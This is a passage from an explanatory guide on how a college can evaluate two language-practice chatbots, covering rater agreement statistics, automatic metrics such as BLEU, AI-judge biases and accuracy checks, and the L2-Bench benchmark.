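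| Coherence | "Was the conversation logical and interesting?" | It asks two things at once | For teachers, after each reply: "Does this ignore or contradict anything already said? Which turn?" |
| Task completion | "Did you complete the task?" | Learners may think they did when they didn't | For teachers: "Who first mentioned the refund, the learner or the chatbot?" |
| Learner suitability | "Is this language suitable for A2?" | A teacher has to guess | For learners, in their first language, after hearing a reply again: "What did the assistant offer you?" |

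### When 92% agreement gives a low κ

Suppose two teachers judge whether 100 of chatbot B's turns are acceptable. The figures are invented.

| | Teacher 2 accepts | Teacher 2 rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Teacher 1 accepts** | 90 | 4 |
| **Teacher 1 rejects** | 4 | 2 |

They agree on 92 turns, so raw agreement is 0.92. Each teacher accepts 94 turns and rejects 6, so chance agreement is 0.94 × 0.94 + 0.06 × 0.06 ≈ 0.887, and

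κ = (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887) ≈ 0.29

If each teacher had accepted half the turns and they had still agreed on 92, chance agreement would be 0.50 and κ would be 0.84. The actual κ is low because the teachers rarely reject anything. Two people who accept nearly everything will agree most of the time even without looking closely, so κ depends heavily on the few turns that at least one of them rejects. There are ten of these, and the teachers agree on only two.

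With so few rejections, κ is also unstable. If one of the eight disputed turns became a joint rejection, κ would rise from 0.29 to 0.42. Coyne and colleagues had an extreme case. Their teachers said that nearly every comment told the student what to do, but α was −0.004 because they rarely gave their few "no" answers to the same comment.

The college should publish the four counts, along with raw agreement and κ. It can also report agreement separately for each label, calculated as twice the number of turns to which both teachers gave that label, divided by the total number of times they used it. This gives 180/188, or 96%, for acceptance and 4/12, or 33%, for rejection. The teachers can be trusted to recognise an ordinary turn but not yet to identify a bad one, so a count of B's bad turns would depend on which teacher did the counting.

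They should then discuss the eight disputed turns and rewrite the question if they understood it in different ways. Some disagreements will remain. When Coyne and colleagues' teachers reviewed their ratings, those who disagreed sometimes each confirmed their own answer and gave a reason for it. The college should record such turns as disputed instead of forcing a decision. To test a rewritten question, it needs new turns, including more that are likely to be bad. A sample chosen this way can't show how often B goes wrong.

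### Strict and lenient raters

Teachers can rank conversations in the same order and still give different scores. Suppose one teacher gives every conversation a 3 and another gives every conversation a 4. The strict teacher rates 40 conversations with chatbot A and 10 with chatbot B, and the lenient one rates 10 with A and 40 with B. A averages 3.2 and B averages 3.8, although neither teacher saw any difference between them.

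A simple way to put raters' scores on a common scale is to subtract each rater's average and divide by their standard deviation. *Can Language Model Moderators Improve the Health of Online Discourse?* (2023) reports a similar adjustment, which left its overall findings unchanged. But this method assumes that every rater received conversations of similar quality. A teacher who happened to get the worst conversations would look strict, and the adjustment would unfairly raise that teacher's scores.

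A mixed model estimates the chatbots' quality and the raters' strictness together:

score = overall average + chatbot effect + rater effect + learner effect + remainder

The chatbot effect is "fixed", meaning it is a specific difference the college wants to know. The rater and learner effects are "random", meaning the model treats these people as a sample from a larger group and estimates how much people in that group vary. If a teacher has rated only a few conversations, the model moves the estimate of that teacher's strictness towards the average, because a few scores are weak evidence. In the example above, the model would estimate no difference between A and B, since each teacher scored them equally.

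The model can only do this if at least some raters judge both chatbots. If one teacher rates only A and the other only B, the college cannot determine from the ratings whether low scores reflect a strict teacher or a bad chatbot. Two teachers are also too few to estimate how much teachers in general vary, so the college should enter them as fixed effects, with one value for each. Yes/no answers need a logistic version of the model, which predicts the probability of a "yes".

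A rater's strictness can also vary. A teacher who dislikes slang may rate only chatbot A harshly, and Mehri and colleagues note that one person's ratings can change with mood. Smith and colleagues found that scores depended strongly on the day they were collected, so they collected ratings for all their chatbots at the same time.

### What a learner survey can show

*Investigating the impact of chatbot design features on affective variables* (Lee, Lee and Kim, 2026) compared three text chatbots with different personalities. Twenty-two Korean university students, all training in English education, talked to each chatbot about a problem common among young people and then answered questions on a 5-point scale.

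| Personality | Comments on the learner's English | Topic | Enjoyment | Boredom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | When there was an error | Insomnia | 4.97 | 1.78 |
| Warm | After every turn | Dieting | 4.38 | 2.27 |
| Distant and blunt | When there was an error | Phone addiction | 2.85 | 3.30 |

Students enjoyed the blunt chatbot least and found it the most boring, but their anxiety and curiosity did not differ significantly between chatbots. One student felt "constantly scolded" and another stopped the conversation. A survey can reveal such strong dislike, which matters if learners are supposed to practise at home by choice.

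The study can't show which feature caused a smaller difference. The two warm chatbots differed both in topic and in how often they commented on the students' English. Students may have enjoyed the second one less because of the constant comments, or because they didn't want to discuss dieting. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that personality, feedback and topic varied together. They also kept no chat logs, so they couldn't check whether each chatbot had followed its instructions.

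The enjoyment scale included the item "The chatbot is friendly", so a chatbot instructed to be distant would lose points for following its instructions. The mean and standard deviation reported for the first chatbot's enjoyment scores also can't both be right. They are 4.97 and 0.76, but with that mean on a 5-point scale, the standard deviation can't exceed about 0.35. The ranking may still be correct, since the students' comments support it, but the college shouldn't quote the 4.97.

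None of this shows whether anyone learned more from a chatbot they liked, and satisfaction was unrelated to uptake among the learners of German.

### Novelty, order and politeness

Each student in Lee and colleagues' study used each chatbot once. After one session, a learner may be impressed by the novelty of talking to a machine, or annoyed by a button they will understand next time. The college should therefore repeat its questions after several weeks of use. It should also count the learners who have stopped using the chatbot by then, because a survey of current users will miss many who were dissatisfied.

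The order in which learners try the chatbots can affect their ratings, because they judge the second against the first and have already practised the task once. Lee and colleagues tested three chatbots and randomly assigned students across all six possible orders. With two chatbots, half the learners should start with A and half with B. This balances the effect of practice across the group, but it doesn't fix the comparison if trying A first lowers ratings of B more than trying B first lowers ratings of A. The college can check for this by comparing ratings from the first sessions only.

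The exercises need the same treatment. In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026), computer science students compared a human tutor with an AI tutor, and nine warned that the difference they felt might be due to the problems they had worked on. If the kettle card always goes with A and a harder card with B, learners may blame B for the difficulty of its card.

Learners may also give good ratings out of politeness. Lee and colleagues recruited students from the first author's course and gave them extra credit for taking part. They told the students that their decision whether to take part wouldn't affect their grades, but some may still have wanted to please their lecturer. At the college, someone who doesn't teach the learners should collect the answers, without names, and explain that the college built neither chatbot and wants to hear about faults. "What was the worst moment?" is easier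 to answer honestly than "Did you like it?" because it assumes there was one. The most reliable sign of interest is whether learners open the chatbot in a week when nobody has asked them to.

### A rating plan for the college

The college could invite 24 of its sixty learners, 12 at A2 and 12 at B1. Each does one role-play with each chatbot, a week apart, which gives 48 conversations. The college uses two role cards of similar difficulty and, within each level, balances the order of the chatbots and which card goes with each chatbot.

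| Raters | What they do | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 24 learners | After each role-play, hear three replies again and explain them in their first language; point out where they felt lost or rushed. After the second, say which chatbot they would use at home, and why | Both of their own conversations |
| Two teachers | Listen with a transcript and mark behaviours turn by turn; add one overall score | 32 conversations each, including 16 that both rate |
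| Two people with shop experience | Mark any reply that an assistant wouldn't say to this customer | The 16 conversations that both teachers rate |

The 16 shared conversations are both role-plays from eight randomly chosen learners. Each teacher also rates both role-plays from eight other learners. The same teacher always judges a learner's conversations with A and B, so a strict teacher lowers both scores and the comparison stays fair. At 15 minutes per conversation, each teacher needs eight hours. The college should mix the two chatbots within every rating session and have each teacher rate four conversations again a week later to see how consistent each teacher's ratings are.

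Before they start rating, the teachers practise on three recordings from outside the sample and compare their marks with agreed answers after each one. Finch and colleagues trained their raters this way, and for most labels they accepted only people who made mistakes on fewer than three turns of the third conversation. The college can't hide which chatbot is speaking, because only B corrects learners, but it can keep the prices and vendors' names from the teachers.

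It should also decide in advance which results would change its decision. For example, it might reject a chatbot if more than six of the 24 learners misunderstood its offer, however much they enjoyed the conversation. It should give little weight to small differences in preference. If each learner chose between two chatbots by tossing a coin, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 10 would occur more than half the time, while one at least as uneven as 18 to 6 would occur only about 2% of the time.

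## Scoring conversations automatically

Sixty learners who each practise twice a week produce 120 conversations. At 15 minutes per conversation, a teacher would need 30 hours a week to mark them all. A program can score them in minutes, but the college first has to find out how closely its scores match the teachers' judgements.

### Comparing a reply with a reference answer

The oldest automatic measures compare a chatbot's reply with one that a person wrote for the same point in the conversation. The best known is BLEU, which researchers introduced in 2002 for machine translation. It calculates what share of the reply's words also occur in the reference answer, then does the same for sequences of two, three and four words, and combines the four shares:

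BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share for single words, p₂ for pairs, and so on. BP lowers the score when the reply is shorter than the reference and otherwise equals 1.

Suppose a learner has explained that her kettle doesn't heat, and the reference answer is "Would you like a refund or a replacement?"

| Reply | Words | Pairs | Threes | Fours | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
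| "I can give you your money back or a new kettle." | 3 of 11 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 8 | 0 |
| "Would you like a coffee or a biscuit?" | 6 of 8 | 4 of 7 | 2 of 6 | 1 of 5 | 0.41 |

The first reply makes the same offer as the reference in easier words but scores zero, or slightly above zero in some versions of BLEU that replace the zeros with small values. The second reply is absurd but shares more of the reference's wording.

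Researchers designed later measures to fix this. METEOR accepts synonyms, BERTScore compares words by meaning, and several others need no reference answer because they score how well a reply fits the conversation. *A Comprehensive Assessment of Dialog Evaluation Metrics* (Yeh, Eskenazi and Mehri, 2021) compared 23 measures on ten collections of replies and conversations that people had rated. Six of the collections had reference answers, and on those BLEU's correlation with the ratings of single replies was between −0.05 and 0.22. Newer measures did better, but not consistently. GRADE reached 0.57 on one collection and 0.12 on another. Most measures did best on the data their developers had originally used.

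Averages over many conversations were more reliable. On a collection with 20 chatbots, a measure called FlowScore had a correlation of 0.15 with the ratings of individual conversations, but 0.91 with the chatbots' average ratings. The higher correlation is less reassuring for a college with two chatbots, because a measure can only rank them correctly or incorrectly. On one collection with two systems, more than half of the measures ranked them incorrectly, although the systems may have been close in quality.

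Yeh and colleagues also found that counting shared words worked better on replies from simple systems, probably because the bad replies contained irrelevant words. Current chatbots rarely make such obvious mistakes. Comparing output with a reference still makes sense when there is only one right answer, as with the word error rate for speech recognition, but a shop assistant can make the same offer in dozens of ways.

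### How an AI judge works

An AI judge is a language model that reads a conversation and scores it according to written instructions. The evaluator chooses the judge's input, the criteria it applies and the format of its output.

The judge needs the whole conversation so far, the role card and the learner's level to assess a question such as chatbot B's "When did you buy it?" The college should give the judge an exact transcript, because B's own transcript may hide speech recognition errors. Even an exact transcript usually leaves out timing. *MultiTalk* (2026), which tests speech models in long group conversations, uses an AI judge to score transcripts, and the researchers note that these scores do not directly measure response delays or the timing of interruptions.

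The instructions usually include a rubric describing what each score means. In *AFRILANGTUTOR*, Belay, Nahin and colleagues (2026) trained AI tutors for English speakers learning African languages and used GPT-5.2 as the judge. It gave each answer 1, 3, 5 or 7 on four qualities, with a short reason for each score. For "coherence and naturalness", a 7 requires smooth transitions and an encouraging tone, while an answer that gets a 5 is logical but may feel "a bit mechanical". These descriptions are more helpful than bare numbers, but the scale combines organisation with tone, so a well-organised but rude answer has no obvious score.

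Yes-or-no questions avoid this by asking about one thing at a time. The judge in *EduFair-Bench* (2026) answers such questions about five teaching decisions in each tutor turn. After four workshops to refine the rubric, three people labelled 180 turns to check the judge. Its agreement with them ranged from 0.79 to 1.00, depending on the question. The workshops may have contributed as much to this agreement as the yes-or-no format did.

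To check coherence, the college could ask the judge, "Does this turn ask for something the customer has already said? If so, quote the customer's words." The quotation lets a teacher check the answer in seconds, but it won't necessarily make the judge more accurate. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 judges on 2,205 pairs of written answers in seven languages. Asking judges for reasons did not consistently improve their agreement with people, and judges could give reasons that fully supported a verdict that people disagreed with.

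An evaluator can also give the judge a reference reply, as Yang and colleagues did in *TACT* with the real teacher's turn. The reply shows what a good move looks like, but the judge may then mark down a different move that is just as good, a problem BLEU also has. For the kettle exercise, the facts on the role card are a safer guide for the judge than a reference reply.

### Length, position and family bias

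AI judges often prefer longer replies. Ten of the 12 judges that Mikhailov and colleagues tested chose the longer answer more often than people did. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found the same preference in most of its five judges, although Claude Sonnet 4 preferred shorter replies. A preference for length would favour chatbot A, whose turns are longer than B's. The college can check for this by comparing the judge's scores for replies of similar length.

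According to *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), judges also give higher scores to answers with a confident tone, even when the content is wrong. This problem matters more for tutors, because a confident but false grammar explanation might score well.

When a judge compares two replies, their order can affect the result. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four families of open models (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) as judges, showing them pairs of replies in both orders, for 9,312 judgements in all. In 55.4% of cases, the judge picked a different winner when the order was reversed. Random choice would produce a different winner about half the time. The usual remedy is to ask in both orders and record a tie if the winners differ. This cancels the bias, but here it would turn more than half of the comparisons into ties. Asking yes-or-no questions about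 one conversation at a time avoids the problem.

Awuni and colleagues also measured whether judges favour replies from their own model family. The obvious method is to compare a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others. By that method the Qwen judge seemed strongly biased, by 16 percentage points, and the Yi judge not at all. But Qwen's replies were the best of the four and Yi's the worst, so the method confuses bias with quality. The researchers instead compared how different judges treated the same family's replies:

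family bias = support from the same-family judge − average support from the other judges

Qwen's replies received 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the others, a bias of 7.6 points. Yi's replies received 49.7% from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the others, also a bias of 7.6 points. Across all four families, the bias ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points.

Other results are mixed. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own replies higher scores even after the study adjusted for quality, while two weaker Claude models showed almost no such bias and Llama 3 8B gave its own replies lower scores. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no family bias in its data. Most of these judges are now old, and newer models may behave differently. The college should ask which language model each chatbot uses and choose a judge from another family. Even if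 it uses several judges, it should check their scores against human ratings, because the judges can agree and all be wrong.

### Conversation quality and teaching quality

AI judges can match people closely on the general quality of a conversation. *Conversation Coach* (Wu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon system in which managers rehearse difficult conversations aloud with a simulated employee, a format much like the kettle exercise. Three people scored 54 conversations on six qualities, such as whether the employee stayed in role and seemed authentic. The AI judge agreed with the people more closely (κ = 0.81) than they agreed with each other (κ = 0.67). However, four different judge models agreed with one another only moderately (κ = 0.41), so a good result for one judge may not hold for another.

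Teaching is often harder to judge. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026), eight people with maths tutoring experience rated tutors' replies. An AI judge's scores correlated with theirs at 0.79 for how caring a reply was, but only 0.54 for how useful it was.

The most discouraging result is in *Unifying AI Tutor Evaluation* (Maurya, Srivatsa and colleagues, 2024), where the scores of two AI judges, Prometheus2 and Llama-3.1-8B, mostly correlated negatively with human labels. The paper's benchmark, MRBench, has 192 maths conversations in which a student makes a mistake or is confused, and 1,596 replies from human and AI tutors. Four people labelled the replies on eight qualities, and the AI judges scored the same replies. The human labellers' agreement was κ = 0.71 on the conversations that two of them labelled. On whether a reply gave useful guidance,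 the correlation for Prometheus2 ranged from −0.72 to 0.04, depending on which tutor had written the replies. Its correlations were consistently positive only for human-likeness, where they ranged from 0.01 to 0.18.

The judges may have read the scale backwards, since 1 was the best score and 3 the worst for most qualities. That can't fully explain the negative correlations, because they also appeared for giving away the answer, where 3 was best. Still, an evaluator can avoid the risk by having the judge answer in words. Maurya and colleagues call their test preliminary, since it used one prompt and two judges.

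Later systems did better. In a 2025 competition, more than 50 teams tried to predict whether human raters had labelled four of these qualities "yes", "to some extent" or "no" (Kochmar, Maurya and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BEA 2025 Shared Task on Pedagogical Ability Assessment*). The table compares the best results with a program that always gives the most common label. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the three labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one.

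| What the system judged | Accuracy, commonest label | Accuracy, best system | Macro F1, commonest label | Macro F1, best system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the tutor recognise the mistake? | 73.6% | 88.0% | 28.3% | 71.8% |
| Did it show where the mistake was? | 58.1% | 76.8% | 24.5% | 59.8% |
| Did it give useful guidance? | 53.1% | 70.5% | 23.1% | 58.3% |
| Was it clear what to do next? | 49.2% | 75.6% | 22.0% | 70.9% |

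The best systems clearly learned something, but guidance remained the hardest quality to judge. The choice of measure also made a large difference to the results. *NeuralNexus at BEA 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports an accuracy of 89.7% for recognising mistakes when "yes" and "to some extent" count as the same label, compared with 82.6% for always answering "yes". With three separate labels, the same system had a macro F1 of 58.4% and ranked 37th.

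Many teams trained models on labelled replies instead of only writing instructions for an existing model. *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) also uses a small model trained for scoring. Such training takes thousands of labelled replies, which a single college is unlikely to have.

The difference between conversation and teaching has exceptions. *EduFair-Bench* got good agreement on narrow teaching questions, and judges can do badly on naturalness. Mikhailov and colleagues asked which of two answers was more relevant and which was more human-like. The best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a macro F1 of 58.5% for relevance but only 40.2% for human-likeness. The human raters may be partly responsible for the low score on human-likeness. They called 95.1% of the French pairs equally natural but only 2.5% of the Hindi ones, so they probably applied different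 standards. All 12 judges date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger models may do better. Judges are still more likely to agree with people on a narrow question, such as "Did the tutor supply the past tense?", than on a broad one, such as "Was this good teaching?"

### When the judge knows the language less well

An AI judge trained on little text in a language may miss errors in it. Belay and colleagues chose GPT-5.2 as their judge because GPT models lead a ranking of performance in African languages, but even the best available judge may not be good enough. They compared its scores with those of native speakers on 100 answers in each of ten languages, including Amharic, Yoruba and Zulu. The native speakers usually gave higher scores, and the gap was larger for teaching quality and linguistic accuracy than for coherence and naturalness.

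The judge may have failed to recognise good Yoruba or Zulu, or the native speakers may have been generous. Average scores can't show which explanation is right, or whether the judge and the speakers found fault with the same answers. Evaluators need to know whether they did, because a beginner can't tell when a word is invented.

The choice of measure reversed the ranking of the two tutors that Belay and colleagues trained. On chrF++, which counts short sequences of letters and words shared with a reference answer, the tutor based on Gemma beat the one based on Llama by 35.9 to 30.0. GPT-5.2 rated the Llama tutor higher, by 69.9% to 65.9%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had generated the reference answers, so chrF++ partly measured how closely a tutor matched Gemini's wording. A school choosing between these tutors would need speakers of the language to compare them.

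These models handle English best, but the college's judge still has to interpret learners' English. It could misread "You can give me other?" as chatbot A did, and then approve A's reply.

### Checking a judge against teachers

The college decides to test whether an AI judge can detect when chatbot B's turn ignores or contradicts something already said. It writes the judge's instructions using conversations from the 24 learners in its rating plan, then tests the judge on 200 randomly chosen chatbot turns from other learners' conversations on the course. Using different turns from the same learners' conversations for the two stages would make the judge look better than it is, because the test would repeat phrases and mistakes from the conversations used to write the instructions.

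Two teachers label the 200 turns without seeing the judge's answers, discuss their disagreements and call 20 bad. The judge assesses each turn five times, and the college flags a turn if at least three answers are "bad". The results are invented.

| | Teachers: bad | Teachers: acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge flags** | 12 | 18 |
| **Judge passes** | 8 | 162 |

- Accuracy is (12 + 162) / 200, or 87%. A program that approved every turn would be right 90% of the time.
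- Recall is 12 of the 20 bad turns, or 60%.
- Precision is 12 of the 30 flagged turns, or 40%.

The 87% looks high only because bad turns are rare. *Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies* (2026) calls its judge reliable because its accuracy was at least 80% on every pass-or-fail criterion, but that accuracy means little unless we also know what share of conversations passed. The college's recall is also uncertain because it was measured on only 20 bad turns, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 39% to 78%.

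Planted faults provide a quick first check, and *SIT-Eval* (2026) calibrates its judge on conversations with known outcomes. But a planted fault may be easier to find than a natural one. Wu and colleagues planted 28 breaches of confidentiality in 148 conversations, and all four models they tested caught every one, with a precision of 85% to 93%. The college shouldn't expect the same accuracy from a judge looking for natural faults, such as a forgotten Saturday.

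#### Choosing a threshold

The college can make the judge stricter or more lenient by changing how many of the five answers it takes to flag a turn.

| Answers needed to flag a turn | Bad turns caught | Acceptable turns flagged | Recall | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 5 | 18 of 20 | 54 of 180 | 90% | 25% | 72% |
| At least 3 of 5 | 12 of 20 | 18 of 180 | 60% | 40% | 87% |
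| All 5 | 6 of 20 | 2 of 180 | 30% | 75% | 92% |

The threshold with the highest accuracy misses 14 of the 20 bad turns. If teachers will check every flagged turn, the lowest threshold is the most useful, because they would read 72 turns instead of 200 and find 18 of the 20 bad ones. If the software will warn learners automatically that B has made a mistake, even the highest threshold may be too low, because one warning in four would be false. After choosing a threshold on these turns, the college should confirm the results on a sample from new learners.

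Repeating the judgement shows how consistent the judge is, but not whether it is right, because a judge that misreads "other" may make the same mistake all five times.

#### Estimating how often the chatbot goes wrong

The share of flagged turns is a poor estimate of the share of bad ones. With the middle threshold, the judge flagged 15% of turns although only 10% were bad. The college can correct for this if it knows the judge's recall and its false-alarm rate, the share of acceptable turns that it flags (here 18 / 180, or 10%):

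share of bad turns = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

For these 200 turns, the correction gives (0.15 − 0.10) / (0.60 − 0.10), or 10%. If the judge flags 20% of turns the following month, the estimate is 20%, so a five-point rise in flags means a ten-point rise in bad turns. The correction also magnifies any error in the recall figure, and it is valid only if the judge makes mistakes at the same rate as before. The college would need to label a sample of chatbot A's turns before applying the correction to A, because the judge may be less accurate on A's slang.

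#### Checking again after an update

Companies update both chatbots and judges, sometimes without changing the product's name. The college should use a fixed version of the judge if the provider offers one, keep the labelled turns, and rerun the judge on them whenever its model or instructions change. If B changes, the teachers need to label a new random sample of its turns, because the new version may make different mistakes.

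### What a machine can score now

| Quality | What software can do | What still needs people |
|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | Measure turn length, floor share and delays, and count features such as "oh" and "well" | People with shop experience decide whether an assistant would say this |
| Coherence | Flag repeated questions and contradictions for a teacher to check | Learners explain what they meant |
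| Task completion | Compare the result with the role card and find who first mentioned each fact | Teachers judge the learner's wording and whether the chatbot's help was necessary |
| Learner suitability | Estimate difficulty over many replies with word lists and classifiers | Learners show what they understood, and teachers judge whether corrections suited them |

Task completion is the easiest to score automatically, because the role card states what has to happen and the transcript usually shows who said what. The college should still check a sample by hand, particularly where the speech recogniser may have changed a learner's answer. An AI judge can reduce how much teachers have to read to assess coherence, if it catches enough of the bad turns in a local test. Software can measure many parts of naturalness, but the evidence for AI judges is too weak for the college to rely on their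 overall ratings of it. Learner suitability needs the most human judgement, because a transcript can show that a learner said "yes" to a refund but not whether she understood the offer.

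## Using benchmarks and simulated learners

Collecting and marking recordings of the college's own learners takes weeks. A benchmark is quicker because someone else has already written the tasks and scored the models. A simulated learner, which is a language model instructed to write or speak like a learner, can hold hundreds of conversations with a chatbot overnight. Neither method involves real learners, so the evaluator has to work out which results would still hold with them.

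### What a benchmark score covers

Benchmarks are most useful to a developer who has to choose one model out of twenty. A buyer can also use them to check a vendor's claims, after finding out what the tasks were, which learners they covered and who decided what counted as a good answer. A benchmark's name can be misleading. For example, TutorBench, from Scale Labs, has 1,490 prompts that test tutoring, but only in physics, chemistry, biology, calculus, statistics and computer science, so a high score is weak evidence of how well a model handles English conversation.

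L2-Bench is much closer to the college's needs. Oxford University Press developed it with academic researchers and published results for nine models in July 2026. The team took 12 competencies from established frameworks for language teaching, including the CEFR, and divided them into 31 narrower skills. Language models drafted the 1,000 tasks, and experts revised them. The person asking is a teacher in 71.1% of the tasks and a learner in only 9.1%. A teacher might want a 45-minute lesson based on a text about AI and music, while a learner might want help with panicking when speaking English in front of others. One of the 12 competencies, acting as a "conversational exchange partner", matches what chatbot A does; the other 11 do not.

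Each task has a list of pass-or-fail criteria with weights from −10 to +10. Some criteria apply only to that task, some to every task that tests the same skill, and some, such as using language at the learner's level, to the whole benchmark.

task score = sum of the weights of all criteria met / sum of the positive weights

A negative criterion describes something the answer should avoid, and its weight reduces the total only if the answer does it. Totals below zero count as zero.

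L2-Bench has five criteria that apply to conversation partners in general. In this invented example, the key word of the exercise is "refund". The learner says, "I buy this kettle Saturday." The assistant asks what is wrong with it, and she answers, "Yes." Chatbot A replies at once, "Not heating up, is it? I'll get you a refund." Chatbot B takes 2.6 seconds and says, "Is the water hot or cold? And it's 'I bought', because Saturday is in the past."

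| Criterion | Weight | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the key language | +6 | Met | Not met |
| Replies without too much delay | +8 | Met | Not met |
| Takes account of what the learner said earlier | +6 | Met | Met |
| Simplifies, or uses the learner's first language, after an inappropriate answer | +8 | Not met | Met |
| Includes a teacher's explanation | −7 | No | Yes |
| Score | | 20/28 = 71% | 7/28 = 25% |

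A scores nearly three times as much as B, even though A named the fault and offered the refund for her, because none of the five criteria concerns who does the talking. B also loses seven points for a correction that would suit a tutor, because L2-Bench treats giving feedback as a separate competency. A real task would have more criteria, so these percentages only illustrate the method. The second row would be hard for the AI judge to score, because its published prompt includes the task, a reference answer, the reply and the criterion, but not the response time.

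### The L2-Bench results

| Model | All tasks | 95% interval | Adjusted for length | Learners' questions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.5% | 84.9–86.2% | 84.0% | 81.5% |
| GPT 5.4 | 84.1% | 83.4–84.8% | 80.9% | 78.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.4% | 82.7–84.2% | 83.7% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.7% | 80.0–81.4% | 81.7% | 80.9% |

The models' ranking depends on the column. GPT 5.4 falls to fourth place when the score penalizes long answers, which matters for a chatbot that should give the learner room to contribute. It also ranks last of these four on learners' questions, but with only about 90 questions, differences of a point or two mean little.

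All nine models did relatively well at planning lessons and activities, and less well at conversation, giving feedback and evaluating a learner's performance. As a conversation partner, GPT 5.4 did worse than three cheaper or smaller models: Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2.5 and Haiku 4.5. Edgell and colleagues warn that single-reply tasks may overstate or understate a model's ability to interact. In *Which LLM do you think is best for language learning?*, Knight and Edgell (2026) say the next phase will include tasks with several turns. They also report that models did noticeably worse with lower-level learners, and that the best model can cost about 100 times as much as a cheaper alternative.

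The team also reports that the top three models scored 69.9% to 73.4% on 267 hard tasks. It chose these tasks because all three models had scored below 80% on them, so lower scores were inevitable.

In late November 2026, the newest post on the benchmark's blog, which Oxford University Press runs, was from July. OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, so the table is a poor guide to which model is best now. The models' weaknesses on particular types of task may last longer than the ranking, but nobody has yet used L2-Bench to check.

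### Whose standard, and how firm it is

The team asked 221 practitioners in 45 countries to review 474 of the tasks. Most had more than ten years' experience, and over half worked in the UK, Italy, Spain, Poland or Germany. They rated the tasks 4.42 out of 5 for authenticity and the criteria 4.18 out of 5 for adequacy. This is good evidence that the tasks resemble teachers' work.

The practitioners were less impressed by the reference answers. In a blind comparison, they preferred them to Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers 51.3% of the time, short of the team's 70% target. When they marked the reference answers against the criteria, only 80.9% of their verdicts were passes. A perfect score may therefore be unrealistic, and a model that scores 85.5% hasn't necessarily failed on the other 14.5%.

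Practitioners who marked the same answer gave the same verdict on 89.8% of criteria, but α was only 0.362. It was probably low because nearly all the verdicts were the same, which also lowered κ for the college's two teachers. If about 91% of verdicts were passes, chance would produce about 84% agreement, and α would be roughly (0.898 − 0.84) / (1 − 0.84) ≈ 0.36.

The AI judge reached a κ of 0.746 against the practitioners' majority vote. The α measures how well individual practitioners agreed with each other, while the majority vote cancels out some individual mistakes, so the two figures don't show that the judge was twice as reliable as the practitioners.

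Suppose every practitioner is right on 90% of criteria and they make their mistakes independently. Two of them will agree 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time. A majority of three is right 97.2% of the time, so a fourth practitioner will agree with it about 88% of the time. The fourth is no more accurate than the others, but has a higher agreement rate because it is measured against a majority vote. A fair test would compare each practitioner with the majority of the rest, and then do the same for the judge.

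It is also unclear which judge scored 0.746. The main text attributes the score to Claude Sonnet 4.6, the judge the team used, but an appendix attributes it to DeepSeek V3.2 and lists Sonnet at 0.719. The team chose Sonnet partly because it gave the same 76 verdicts all three times it was asked.

#### Small gaps at the top

The 95% intervals account for the choice of tasks but not for the judge's mistakes. The intervals of GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro overlap, although Edgell and colleagues write that neighbouring models' intervals overlap only in the middle of the ranking. The difference between the two models could still be real, since all the models did the same tasks and a direct comparison would be more sensitive. The judge's mistakes are a bigger concern, because its verdicts differ from people's on nearly one criterion in ten, and a slight bias towards one model's style could produce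 the 1.4-point gap between first and second place.

The judge also comes from the same family as the winner. To check for favouritism, the team compared the judge's verdicts with DeepSeek's on 326 criteria and found 92.3% agreement. However, the check used only answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, so it can't show whether the judge scores GPT or Gemini more harshly. The team accepts that the gaps between the top three may be within its method's margin of error. The gaps of 20 and 35 points between Opus and the two weakest models are far too large for that error to explain.

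#### Using the tasks directly

The tasks and scoring software are free to use. *How capable is AI in language education?* (Edgell, Pattis and Knight, 2026) suggests filtering the tasks by learners' age, level and setting, or scoring another AI system on them. The college could look for conversation tasks with adults at A2 to B1. Each competency has 80 to 110 tasks and about a third of all tasks concern adults, so perhaps ten would remain if the levels are evenly spread. Judging by the published standard errors, the standard deviation of a model's scores across tasks is about 11 points. An average over ten tasks would have a margin of error of about 8 points either way.

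The college would gain more from reading those ten tasks and borrowing their criteria. Even a precise score would apply to a model with its default settings, while A and B add their vendors' instructions and a voice to the model.

### Making rare situations common

Evaluators can use a simulated learner to test a whole conversation. *SIT-Eval*, built for maths tutoring, does this because some of the situations that cause trouble hardly ever occur in ordinary recordings. At each turn, the software picks one of nine equally likely actions and instructs the simulated student to perform it, such as asking for the answer or changing the subject.

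Twelve rules state what the tutor should do in each situation. For example, when a student gets a step right, the tutor should praise them and ask a leading question without revealing the next step. An AI judge checks only the rules that apply to each turn. The eight models tested struggled most to clarify ambiguous messages and to ask questions that lead students to work things out for themselves.

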